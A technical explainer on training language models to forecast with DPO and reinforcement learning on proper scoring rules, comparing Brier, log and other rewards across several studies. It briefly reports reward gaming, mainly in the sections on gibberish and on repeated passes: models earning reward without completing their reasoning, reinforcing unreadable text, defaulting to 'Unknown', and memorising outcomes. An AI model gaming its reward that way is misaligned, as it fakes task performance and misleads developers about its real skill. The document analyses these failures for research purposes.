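The number β controls how far training can move the model from the original. Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss from a different problem, in which a model receives a reward for each answer minus a penalty, multiplied by β, for drifting from the original model. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a small β allows large changes. In DPO, the rewards are inferred from the rankings, on the assumption that one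 answer ranks above another with probability σ(its reward minus the other answer's reward). Turtel and colleagues set β to 0.1.

They call the method *self-play*. *SPRec* (2024), a paper on recommender systems, traces the term to programs that learned Go and chess by playing against themselves, and describes its looser use for language models that learn from data their earlier versions generated. The forecasting method is self-play only in this looser sense. The two forecasts come from the same model, neither is a reply to the other, and the model does not generate a new set of forecasts to train on after it has improved. By contrast, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question, and each must respond to what the other has said.

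### What the training gained

Turtel and colleagues tested the models on 2,300 questions that resolved between 25 December 2024 and 23 January 2025. As a control, they trained a second copy of each model on the same pairs but picked the winner of each pair at random. If training on these answers and the news in them was enough to improve the forecasts, the control would improve too.

| Model | Original | Random winners | Winners by outcome |
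|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

The scores are mean Brier scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model and a leading one in 2024, scored 0.196. The study found no statistically significant difference between its score and that of either trained model.

DeepSeek-R1 14B's gain of 0.015 depended entirely on the real outcomes, but a third of Phi-4's gain also appeared when the winning forecasts were picked at random. Turtel and colleagues suggest that Phi-4 had more to learn from the articles because its original training data ended earlier. Picking winners at random also removes information about how often Polymarket questions resolve yes, so some of the remaining gain may come from learning that rate.

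The timing of the news may also explain the result. Halawi and colleagues had warned against choosing the prediction date by counting back from the day a question resolved. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so a prediction date chosen this way hints at a yes when it falls long before the deadline. Turtel and colleagues collected news from 14 days before resolution, and their prompt listed the current date and the question's closing date. If the current date was also set 14 days before resolution, the prompt contained this hint. Every version of the model would have seen it, but only the version trained on real outcomes could have learned what it meant, so the control does not rule out this explanation.

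At least one listed test question also seems too old for the test set. It asks whether Narendra Modi will win re-election, which he did in June 2024, half a year before the test period began.

### When the closer forecast is the worse one

The ranking step has a flaw that more data would not fix. Of two forecasts, the higher is closer to the outcome if the event happens, and the lower is closer if it doesn't. The chance that the higher forecast ranks first is therefore the true probability of the event, however far apart the two forecasts are.

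Unlike the ranking, the expected Brier score depends on how far each forecast is from the outcome. If an event has probability q, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), so the higher of two forecasts a and b is better only if q is above their midpoint, (a + b)/2. But the higher forecast ranks first whenever the event happens, so it wins more often than it loses if q is above 0.5. If q is between 0.5 and the midpoint, the worse forecast usually wins.

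Turtel and colleagues' example of two forecasts, 4% and 8%, with a midpoint of 6%, shows how easily this happens. If the true probability is 8%, the second forecast is exactly right, but the first ranks higher whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 92% of the time.

Like absolute error, ranking by closeness is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and answering 0 or 1 wins most often. Human forecasting contests have the same problem. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they believe has a 20% chance. By reporting a probability above 0.9, the first forecaster would expect to win 80% of the time. The paper proves that no fixed rule for picking the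 winner from the forecasts and outcomes can always make honesty the single best strategy.

Squaring the error in the Brier score doesn't change which of two forecasts ranks higher, because the one closer to the outcome also has the smaller squared error. DPO gets the same label whether that forecast is slightly better or much better. Turtel and colleagues remark that the squared error tempers overconfidence by penalising large misses more heavily, which is true when the score itself is the reward but not when it is used only to rank forecasts, as in their method.

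### How far DPO would go

Suppose a model faces many questions it cannot tell apart, each with q = 0.7, and initially answers 0.70 half the time and 0.95 half the time. When the two answers are paired, 0.95 wins 70% of the time, even though its expected Brier score is worse (0.2725, against 0.21 for 0.70).

DPO's loss is lowest when σ(β × log-ratio) equals 0.7, which means β × log-ratio = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. With β = 0.1, the log-ratio is 8.47, so the model would answer 0.95 about 4,800 times for every time it answered 0.70. Dividing by 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, which turns a 70–30 split among the pairs into near-certainty about which number to give.

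With real data the optimum is more extreme, because each question resolves only once and has a single winning answer. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one answer always wins in the data, DPO's optimum gives the other a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The penalty for drifting from the original model then no longer constrains the model. A model with enough capacity could reach this optimum by memorising which answer won each question.

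Training normally stops long before then. The log-ratio starts at zero and grows a little with each update. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that stopping early limits the overfitting. Turtel and colleagues trained a small set of added weights and found that accuracy levelled off after five passes through the data for Phi-4 and four for DeepSeek-R1 14B. If training in the worked example stopped at a log-ratio of 1, the model would answer 0.95 about 73% of the time, which is still a move in the wrong direction but a much smaller one.

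Short training can also improve forecasts, because in many pairs the forecast that usually wins is the better one. If the true probability is 0.9 and the model's forecasts vary between 0.5 and 0.7, the higher forecast wins nine times in ten and is closer to the true probability. Training therefore helps a model whose forecasts are too close to 0.5 by moving them toward 0 or 1, until they become too extreme.

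The results fit this outward push. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the share of forecasts with a Brier score below 0.05 (within about 0.22 of the outcome) rose from 23.22% to 32.78%, and the share with a score above 0.5 (off by more than about 0.7) rose from 7.48% to 8.52%. On 2,300 questions, that is about 220 more very good forecasts and 24 more very bad ones. For Phi-4, the share of very good forecasts rose from 21% to 35.7%, and the share of very bad ones rose from 7.26% to 8.87%. The random controls had no such rise.

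More large misses do not prove overconfidence, since a forecaster who makes confident forecasts more often will also be badly wrong more often. The figures allow a rough check of how often the confident forecasts were right. A forecast above about 0.78 or below about 0.22 scores under 0.05 if it is right and over 0.5 if it is wrong. At least 79% of DeepSeek-R1 14B's forecasts this confident were therefore right after training, compared with at least 75% before. If 80% were right, the forecasts would be well calibrated at an average confidence of 80%, but badly overconfident at 95%. The paper reports neither their average confidence nor any measure of calibration.

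### Making the size of the error count

The most direct fix is to multiply each pair's loss by the difference between the two Brier scores. In the worked example, 0.95 scores better by 0.0875 when the event happens and worse by 0.4125 when it does not. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, these differences become 0.061 in favour of 0.95 and 0.124 in favour of 0.70, so training now favours 0.70. The weights have to come from a proper score. Weighting by the difference in absolute error, which is 0.25 in both cases, would leave the preference for 0.95 unchanged.

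Witkowski and colleagues solve this by choosing the winner by lottery. With two forecasters, each wins with probability one half plus half of its score minus the other's, where scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better. In DPO, the lottery would sometimes mark the worse-scoring answer as the winner. In the example, the 0.70 answer would win 53% of the pairs overall. The lottery makes the labels noisier, but it makes the expected result depend on the expected Brier scores.

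Instead of drawing lots, one can give DPO the probability directly. Arnesen and colleagues did this for debate, basing each speech's reward on a judge model's confidence. They trained the debater to prefer one speech over another with probability σ(γ × reward difference), where γ is a constant they chose. Models trained this way with two versions of the reward beat a debater trained with ordinary DPO in 71% and 67% of debates. In forecasting, the result would depend heavily on γ. With Brier scores as rewards and γ = 1, the worked example favours 0.70. With γ = 20, even a modest difference in reward gives a probability close to 0 or 1, and training favours 0.95 again, by about 50 to 1.

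Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, also criticise DPO for using only the order of two answers. Their method requires the winner to become more likely than the loser by a margin that grows with the difference in score. It outperformed plain DPO at steering the sentiment of film reviews, avoiding toxic text and summarising. But a margin proportional to the Brier difference would not fix the forecasting example, where seven pairs favour 0.95 for every three that favour 0.70. At the start of training, a margin can at most double the push from a single pair, so the seven would still outweigh the three.

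*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) offers the repair that best fits proper scoring. It fits the model's log-ratio for two answers, divided by a constant η, to the difference between their rewards, without naming either answer the winner. The fit minimizes squared error, and the best prediction under squared error is the average. If the rewards are negative Brier scores, the log-ratio therefore settles at η times the difference in expected score, as a proper rule requires.

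The optima for the worked example differ widely:

| Training signal | Answer favoured at the optimum |
|---|---|
| Closer forecast wins | 0.95, by about 4,800 to 1 |
| Closer forecast wins, with a margin equal to the Brier difference | 0.95, by about 2,900 to 1 |
| Closer forecast wins, with pairs weighted by the Brier difference | 0.70, by about 1,100 to 1 |
| Winner chosen by lottery | 0.70, by about 3.5 to 1 |
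| Log-ratio fitted to the Brier difference | 0.70, by about 1.9 to 1 |

The first four rows use β = 0.1, and the last uses the equivalent setting, η = 10. The preference in the last row is mild because the two answers differ by only 0.0625 in expected Brier score.

Gao and colleagues tested their method on summarising, chat and image generation, where it did as well as or better than DPO. These results don't show how well it would work for forecasting, where a single outcome is a very noisy sign of which answer was better.

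Methods that guard against DPO's tendency to overfit would not remove the flaw in the ranking. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours answers on which they agree. This protects against chance patterns in any one part, but with enough questions in each part, all the models would learn that 0.95 usually beats 0.70.

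Because every forecast has a known score, there is little need to turn the scores into rankings. In their later Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues used the negative Brier score as the reward and kept DPO only as a baseline.

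## Reinforcement learning with the score as reward

Using the score itself as the reward preserves how much better one forecast was than another, information that a ranking discards. Most of the later studies use a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek developed to train models on mathematics problems. The model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.

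### One training step

Turtel and colleagues begin each step of their scoring-rule experiments with a prompt containing the question, its prediction date, its resolution criteria and summaries of recent news. They give the model fixed instructions to accept established facts in the news, to weigh experts' predictions as evidence, and to express more uncertainty when the news is insufficient. The model must put its final probability between two markers so that a program can find it.

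One of their questions, dated 3 December 2025, is whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. It comes with ten news summaries. In one from CBS News, an American official says Ukraine has agreed to a peace deal with only "minor details" remaining. In another from Al Jazeera, Russia rules out major concessions. The model writes eight rollouts. One might focus on the CBS report and end with a probability of 0.30, while another might focus on the Al Jazeera report and end with 0.05.

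Once the outcome is known, a program extracts the eight probabilities and scores each one. A rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward of its group. For the i-th of G rollouts,

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G)/G.

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The update makes all of a rollout's tokens slightly more likely if its advantage is positive and slightly less likely if it is negative. The size of the change depends on the size of the advantage. The update excludes tokens in the prompt, so the model does not learn to write news summaries.

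GRPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. In a typical setting, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has changed by 20% in the intended direction. Some developers add a small penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model. Turtel and colleagues left this penalty out of the scoring-rule experiments because it makes the model balance forecast quality against staying close to that copy.

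Each update in those experiments used 32 questions and therefore 256 rollouts. After 200 updates the model had answered 6,400 questions, slightly less than one pass through the training set.

### A worked example with four forecasts

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and four rollouts forecast 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the event happens, their rewards, which are negative Brier scores, are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.30. Subtracting that average from each reward gives the advantages in the second column. If the event doesn't happen, the same rewards appear in reverse order.

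| Forecast | Advantage if yes | Advantage if no | Average at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.34 | +0.26 | −0.16 |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | +0.14 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| 0.8 | +0.26 | −0.34 | +0.08 |

Any single outcome favours the most extreme forecast on the correct side. After a yes, training reinforces a forecast of 0.8 almost twice as strongly as one of 0.6. Similar questions that resolve no correct for this, because training then discourages 0.8 nearly six times as strongly as 0.6. Over seven yeses and three noes, the two forecasts receive equal net reinforcement, which is correct because each is 0.1 away from the true probability of 0.7. If training only ranked the forecasts by closeness to the outcome, 0.8 would rank above 0.6 seven times in ten.

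The advantages shift as the model improves. Once forecasts of 0.2 become rare, the group's average reward rises, and the reward for 0.4, which started out average, falls below it. A forecast of 0.70 has an expected reward only 0.01 higher than 0.60 or 0.80, so training favours it only weakly. Training can reinforce only forecasts that the model produces. If all four rollouts end at 0.2, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, however the event turns out.

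Every reward is zero or negative, so an update that didn't subtract the average would make even good rollouts less likely, though by less than bad ones. Ye and colleagues prove that, with G rollouts, the subtraction leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged and multiplies its size by 1 − 1/G. Each rollout's own reward makes up 1/G of the average, so subtracting the average cancels that share of its effect. The other rollouts' rewards don't change the expected update because, for a given outcome, they don't depend on this rollout's text. The expected update keeps 75% of its size with four rollouts and 94% with the sixteen used in AlphaBet.

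The proof assumes that all the rollouts have the same evidence. This is true when the prompt supplies the news, but each of AlphaBet's rollouts runs its own searches. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, which can change the probability that training favours and make the model overconfident.

### Why not train on yes and no directly?

Because the label is only a yes or a no, a developer could train the model without sampling, using ordinary supervised learning. The developer would give the model the question and the news, read off the probability it assigns to "yes" as its next word, and adjust the weights to improve the log score. The log score is strictly proper, so the true probability still gets the best score on average. The developer can also calculate the exact *gradient*, the direction in which small changes to the weights improve the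 score fastest.

If the model writes no reasoning, reinforcement learning can follow the same gradient, but less precisely. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026), a design for software that sorts court documents and similar items, considers a model that picks an answer at random using its own probabilities. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave that answer. For a yes-or-no question, the expected update is exactly the gradient of the negative Brier score.

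Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the event happens. Training directly on the Brier score pushes that probability up with a strength of 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. Reinforcement learning pushes it up with a strength of 0.67 if the model picks "yes" and 1.00 if it picks "no". The model picks "yes" 60% of the time, so the average is also 0.8. Sampling only adds noise here, so Antunes and colleagues train directly when they know the label.

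Sampling becomes useful when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. No dataset contains the correct reasoning for each question, and because words are discrete, there is no way to change a sentence by a tiny amount and calculate the effect on the score. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems by sampling several lines of reasoning and reinforcing those that lead to better forecasts.

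Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, show how the two gradients fit together. Their model reads a prompt x, writes reasoning z and then gives the true answer y some probability. If the reward is the log of that probability, the gradient is the average, over sampled reasoning, of

log P(y | x, z) × ∇ log P(z | x) + ∇ log P(y | x, z),

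where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights. The first term is the reinforcement-learning part, which favours reasoning that leads to a high probability for the true answer. The second is ordinary supervised learning on the answer, given the reasoning. If the model writes no reasoning, the first term disappears and only supervised learning remains.

In the forecasting studies, the model writes its probability as text, so the number is part of the sample and training uses only a term of the first kind, with the score as its reward. Supervised learning and reinforcement learning also produce models that express uncertainty differently. If the learned probability is 0.7, a supervised model would pick "yes" in 70% of samples, while a model trained by reinforcement learning should write 0.70 every time.

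Reinforcement learning takes far more compute than supervised training because the model must generate several answers to each question, each hundreds or thousands of tokens long, as well as process the question itself. For their Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues trained on eight Nvidia H100 processors for about three days. Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet's much larger model on 128 of the newer H200s.

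### Whether the reasoning earns its cost

The evidence on how much reasoning improves forecasts is mixed. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that on 67% of questions, a model forced to answer immediately gave the same answer it most often reached after reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning only 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Most of the benefit from reasoning came on questions that were hard but answerable.

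Reasoning seems to matter more in *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* (2025), which describes a model that predicts series of measurements. A version trained to answer without reasoning made larger errors on three datasets. The original model also made larger errors when given reasoning written for a different series, or its own reasoning with the main conclusions reversed. Its forecasts therefore depended on the reasoning, although continuing a numerical series is a different task from forecasting events from news.

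Supervised learning beat reinforcement learning in a direct comparison on another forecasting task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained 8-billion-weight models to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. Supervised training on the labels alone reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 71.35% for reinforcement learning with written reasoning. GPT-5, with no special training, scored 61.1%. The study measured only which idea the models picked, so it doesn't show which method produces better probabilities.

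A small supervised model can also correct a larger model's forecasts. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, trained a model with one billion weights to read a question and another model's forecast and return an adjusted probability. It generally did better than models fine-tuned for forecasting, and it also improved those models' forecasts. But it learned from human forecasts as well as outcomes, and it started from a forecast that a larger model had already worked out, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning was unnecessary.

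Rewarding outcomes changes how models reason. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), the measured share of answers that used an explicit forecasting model, such as assuming that a trend will persist or return to its average, rose from 0.25 to 0.96 after training. This doesn't prove that the new reasoning caused the forecasts to improve. Xu and colleagues warn that a reward based on one outcome can also teach a model to write reasoning that merely rationalizes that outcome.

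Training sometimes removes the reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that rewarding the log probability of the reference answer at first shortened the reasoning on every task. It became longer again on mathematics problems with short, checkable answers, but stayed very short on tasks with long answers, where the method performed about as well as supervised learning.

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing outcome-trained forecasters with a separate correction model that has the same data, starting model and computing budget. None of the studies above makes this comparison for news questions, so it remains uncertain how much reinforcement learning gains from written reasoning.

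### Four training methods on Polymarket questions

The Polymarket study by Turtel and colleagues, posted in May 2025 and published that November, compares four training methods. All four start from DeepSeek-R1 14B, which the team also used in its earlier DPO study, and train on the same 10,000 Polymarket questions.

Standard GRPO used four rollouts per question. Modified GRPO was identical except that it didn't divide the advantages by the spread of rewards. ReMax also left out the division, and it replaced the group average with a learned prediction of the reward. All three used the negative Brier score as the reward. DPO instead learned from ranked answers and went through the data four times.

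ReMax did best on the 1,265 later test questions, with a Brier score of 0.199 (95% confidence interval 0.187 to 0.211) and an ECE of 0.067. Its update steps were also twice as large as GRPO's, so its advantage may not come from its different baseline.

The team then added 100,000 questions generated from news and trained with ReMax and modified GRPO on the larger set. The final ReMax result combined seven forecasts for each question.

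| Model | Training questions | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | None | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax | 10,000 | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| Modified GRPO | 110,000 | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts | 110,000 | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | None | 0.202 | 0.093 |

The ensemble of seven forecasts beat the original model by 0.025, a statistically clear difference. Its lead over o1, a far larger general-purpose reasoning model, was smaller and just significant at the 5% level. Modified GRPO's lead over o1 was not significant at that level. Turtel and colleagues say o1 received the same question text but don't specify whether it also saw the news headlines. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, much better than any model.

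Part of the ensemble's gain may come from averaging rather than training, because averaging helps any forecaster whose answers vary. In the worked example, the four forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.30 whether the outcome is yes or no, but their average, 0.50, scores 0.25. The improvement of 0.05 equals the variance of the four forecasts. A fair comparison would also average seven forecasts from the untrained model, but the study reports no such result. Training probably accounts for most of the gain, because modified GRPO scored within 0.002 of the ensemble with no reported ensembling.

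It is harder to judge how much the extra 100,000 questions helped. ReMax improved from 0.199 to 0.190, but the team added the questions and the ensemble at the same time, and the two confidence intervals overlap heavily.

### Future-as-Label and the seven-forecast control

In Future-as-Label (January 2026), Turtel and colleagues included the missing comparison. They trained Qwen3-32B with the log score as the reward, using four rollouts per question and not dividing by the spread of rewards. They report results after 160 updates of 32 questions each, which is one pass through the 5,120 training questions. They fixed this procedure in advance and did not use any held-out questions to decide when to stop.

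For the comparison, the team took the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model for each question. They also tested Qwen3-235B, an untrained model about seven times as large.

| Model | Brier, 293 Metaculus questions | ECE | Brier, 500 generated questions | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, one forecast | 0.2472 | 0.2175 | 0.2432 | 0.1732 |
| Qwen3-32B, seven forecasts | 0.2390 | 0.2289 | 0.2481 | 0.1864 |
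| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.1793 | 0.1042 | 0.1979 | 0.0598 |
| Qwen3-235B, one forecast | 0.2111 | 0.1905 | 0.2260 | 0.1695 |

On the Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score by 0.068, about eight times as much as taking the median of seven forecasts did. Taking the median made the Brier score slightly worse on the generated questions and worsened calibration on both sets. It reduces random variation between rollouts, but if all seven forecasts are too high, the median will be too.

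The Metaculus result matters more because people wrote those questions independently of the training set. A model that had learned only patterns in the automatically generated questions would not have improved so much on Metaculus.

However, the untrained model was a weak starting point. Its 0.2472 is barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 0.50, and its ECE shows that its probabilities were far from the observed frequencies. Applying one simple formula to all its forecasts might have corrected part of that error. The comparison rules out repeated sampling as the main explanation for the improvement, but the study doesn't test such a formula, so it's unclear how much of the improvement required changes to the model's reasoning.

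### Answers with no usable probability

Sometimes a rollout ends without a number the program can read. If the penalty for this is mild, training can reinforce unreadable answers when the other forecasts in the group turn out badly. Suppose an unreadable answer received −0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.50. In a group with three forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and one unreadable answer, a no outcome would give the unreadable answer the highest advantage, +0.185.

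Turtel and colleagues therefore gave unreadable answers a reward of −1 during training for the Polymarket study, the same as the worst possible forecast. In the example, this makes the advantage about −0.38. They used the milder 0.25 loss only in evaluation.

The penalty for an unreadable answer must suit the scoring rule. For the scoring-rule experiments, Turtel and colleagues limited forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the worst valid log score was about −6.9, and they gave unreadable answers −8. A penalty of −1 suits the Brier score, but with the log score it would have made an unreadable answer better than many readable forecasts that turned out wrong. In the final tests, each model failed to give a readable forecast at most 0.27% of the time.

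AlphaBet requires a probability for every option, so an answer can go wrong in more ways. Ye and colleagues deduct up to 1 point if the answer isn't in the required data format, contains something other than numbers, or has probabilities that add up to less than 0.95 or more than 1.05. They deduct up to another 0.5 for attempts to use tools that don't exist. An answer with no usable forecast also receives the worst possible score.

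They prove that these deductions don't change which forecasts are best. A deduction can only lower the reward, and a well-formed answer has none, so the best forecaster that follows the format still gets the highest total. But the deductions do change individual updates, because a badly formatted answer lowers its group's average reward and so raises the advantage of the other answers.

### Why repeated passes teach the outcomes

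Turtel and colleagues showed their model each Polymarket question only once because, they explain, a model that trains on the same questions again "learns the future". An honest probability earns the best reward only on average over many outcomes, and repeating a question adds no new outcome.

Suppose a training set contains 100 questions that the model can't yet tell apart, each with a true probability of 0.7. On the first pass, about 70 resolve yes and push forecasts up, while about 30 resolve no and push them down, and these effects balance at a forecast of 0.7. On later passes, the model can start to recognise individual questions by their names and dates. Each repetition of a question that resolved yes then pushes its forecast towards 1, the best forecast for that question alone. The model's training score can keep improving until it has memorised all 100 outcomes, while its forecasts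 for new questions get worse. Sampling more rollouts of each question doesn't solve this, because they all share the same outcome.

Another precaution is to test saved copies of the model on separate questions during training and keep the best one, as Ye and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues did. A falling score on those questions reveals memorisation that is not visible in the training reward.

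### Gibberish, switched languages and empty guesses

Training reinforces whatever text comes before a lucky forecast, even if the text is unreadable. In the Polymarket study, the model trained with modified GRPO sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-reasoning, as it did on a question about whether the quarterback Patrick Mahomes would run for at least 30 yards in the Super Bowl. Other answers contained sentences that broke off mid-word. These answers still ended in a readable number, which could earn a good reward.

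For the larger runs, Turtel and colleagues added an automatic scorer that deducts reward in proportion to the shares of out-of-place foreign text and gibberish in each answer. It also applies a fixed penalty if the model doesn't explain its forecast, and can add a bonus for the quality of the explanation. With the scorer, gibberish and forecasts of exactly 0 became less common, though some broken phrases remained.

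The scorer's deductions and bonuses leave the true probability as the best answer only if they don't depend on the probability the model forecasts. Scoring confident explanations higher would reward overconfidence. Turtel and colleagues also write that a formatting error sets the reward to zero. Under the negative Brier score, a perfect forecast earns zero, so anyone reusing the rule would need to replace the zero with a penalty.

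Lee and colleagues interpret the penalty for Chinese text as a crude measure of reasoning quality and propose a fuller one. Experts would compare pairs of reasoned answers, and a model trained on their choices would supply part of the reward. This would help separate sound reasoning from luck. However, the outcome would no longer be the only label, and the forecaster might learn to produce whatever reasoning that model scores highly.

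The later scoring-rule experiments used no reward for the reasoning, only a prompt instruction to think in English. The low rate of unreadable answers suggests that a stronger starting model and a short run can avoid the worst failures, although the reasoning may be unreadable even when the final number is not. In the research-idea study, Mule and colleagues had less success with pure reinforcement learning. Their model consistently learned to earn reward without doing the task properly and left its reasoning incomplete, so they fine-tuned it on examples of complete reasoning before applying reinforcement learning.

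Training on open-ended questions can lead to another kind of collapse, in which the model often answers "Unknown" instead of guessing. Chandak and colleagues tested a Brier-style reward of 2c − c² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated probability of being right. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, stating c = 0.10 gives an expected reward of only 0.01, while answering "Unknown" with c = 0 gives 0. Because guessing added so little reward, the model trained this way answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples.

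They fixed this by adding 1 point for a correct guess, which raises the expected reward in the example from 0.01 to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on c, so for any given guess the model still does best by reporting its honest probability. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved. They kept the plain Brier reward for yes-or-no questions, since the model only has to give a probability.

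## Choosing the scoring rule

The Polymarket study used the negative Brier score as the reward, while Future-as-Label used the log score. Both rules are strictly proper, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, they would lead to the same probabilities. But real training stops after a few hundred updates on a few thousand outcomes, so the choice of rule can affect what the model learns.

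### Which errors cost the most

Suppose a model reports 0.01 for an event with a true probability of 0.05. Its expected Brier score is 0.0016 worse than if it had reported 0.05. Reporting 0.54 when the true probability is 0.50 carries the same penalty, because both reports are off by 0.04. Under the log score, the expected penalty is about 0.041 for the first error and about 0.003 for the second, a thirteenfold difference. The log score depends on the ratio of the reported probability to the true one, and 0.01 is a fifth of 0.05, while 0.54 is only 8% higher than 0.50.

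One way to compare proper rules is to imagine many people who use the forecast, each of whom acts only if the forecast probability is above a personal threshold c. If the event happens, everyone who did not act loses 1 − c. If it doesn't, everyone who acted loses c. A proper rule is a weighted sum of these losses, and the rules differ only in the weight they give each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about five times as large at 0.05 as at 0.50 and grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1.

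In their experiments, Turtel and colleagues also tried two rules from the *beta family*, which lets a developer choose how much weight each probability threshold gets. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to thresholds around 0.125, and Beta(8,8) to those around 0.50. Their fifth rule, the *spherical score*, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast probability of "yes".

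Multiplying a scoring rule by a constant changes the size of its penalties but not their ratios. The table therefore divides each penalty by the same rule's penalty for reporting 0.54 when the true probability is 0.50.

| Rule | Reports 0.01, truth 0.05 | Reports 0.09, truth 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 12.9 | 3.6 |
| Brier | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.8 | 15.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

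The two columns also show how each rule treats overconfidence. A report of 0.01 is too confident that the event won't happen, and 0.09 is too cautious by the same amount. The log score penalizes the overconfident report more, the spherical score penalizes the cautious one slightly more, and the Brier score penalizes both equally. *Contrasting probabilistic scoring rules* (2011) shows that this holds in general.

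The differences between the Brier and log scores grow as events become rarer. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the two for an event with a true probability of 0.001. Forecasts of 0.0001 and 0.01 are each wrong by a factor of ten. Relative to forecasting the true probability, the expected penalty for the higher forecast is 100 times that for the lower one under the Brier score, and about five times under the log score. Forecasting 0 adds only 0.000001 to the expected Brier penalty, so training on that score barely discourages a model from doing it. The paper describes the Brier score as suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous.

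### How the rule changes an update

In group-based reinforcement learning, these penalties determine which rollouts training reinforces. Suppose four rollouts forecast 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 for an event with a true probability of 0.05. The table gives each rollout's advantage, averaged over both outcomes.

| Forecast | Brier reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.005 | −0.003 |
| 0.05 | +0.007 | +0.038 |
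| 0.10 | +0.004 | +0.021 |
| 0.20 | −0.016 | −0.056 |

Both rules give 0.05 the highest reward, as they should. But the Brier reward also makes the overconfident 0.01 more likely, because 0.20 is far enough from the truth to pull the group's average below the score for 0.01. The log reward makes 0.01 slightly less likely. If forecasts of 0.20 disappear, the Brier reward starts to make 0.01 less likely too, though only slightly. A short run may end before that happens.

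This extra caution under the log reward comes from a few large updates. The 0.01 rollout has an advantage of +0.087 when the event doesn't happen and −1.73, twenty times as large, in the one case in twenty when it does. Under the Brier reward, the advantages are +0.013 and −0.147, a ratio of eleven. A batch in which several of these unlikely events happen will therefore shift a log-trained model more than a Brier-trained one.

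### Five rules on the same questions

Turtel and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, one with each scoring rule, using the same 7,076 training questions, learning rate and number of updates. The questions came from news between July 2024 and January 2026 and asked about events 7 to 90 days ahead. Each trained model then answered 965 test questions five times. The scores in the table cover all five answers to each question, except that AUC-ROC was calculated for each set of answers and then averaged.

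| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUC-ROC | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |

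Training with each rule improved the model's Brier score. The improvement was 0.021 with the Brier reward (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.031) and 0.013 with Beta(8,8) (0.001 to 0.026, which barely excludes zero). The differences between the other four models are much smaller than the widths of these intervals. The paper also includes estimates of how much bias, information and noise each contributed to the improvements.

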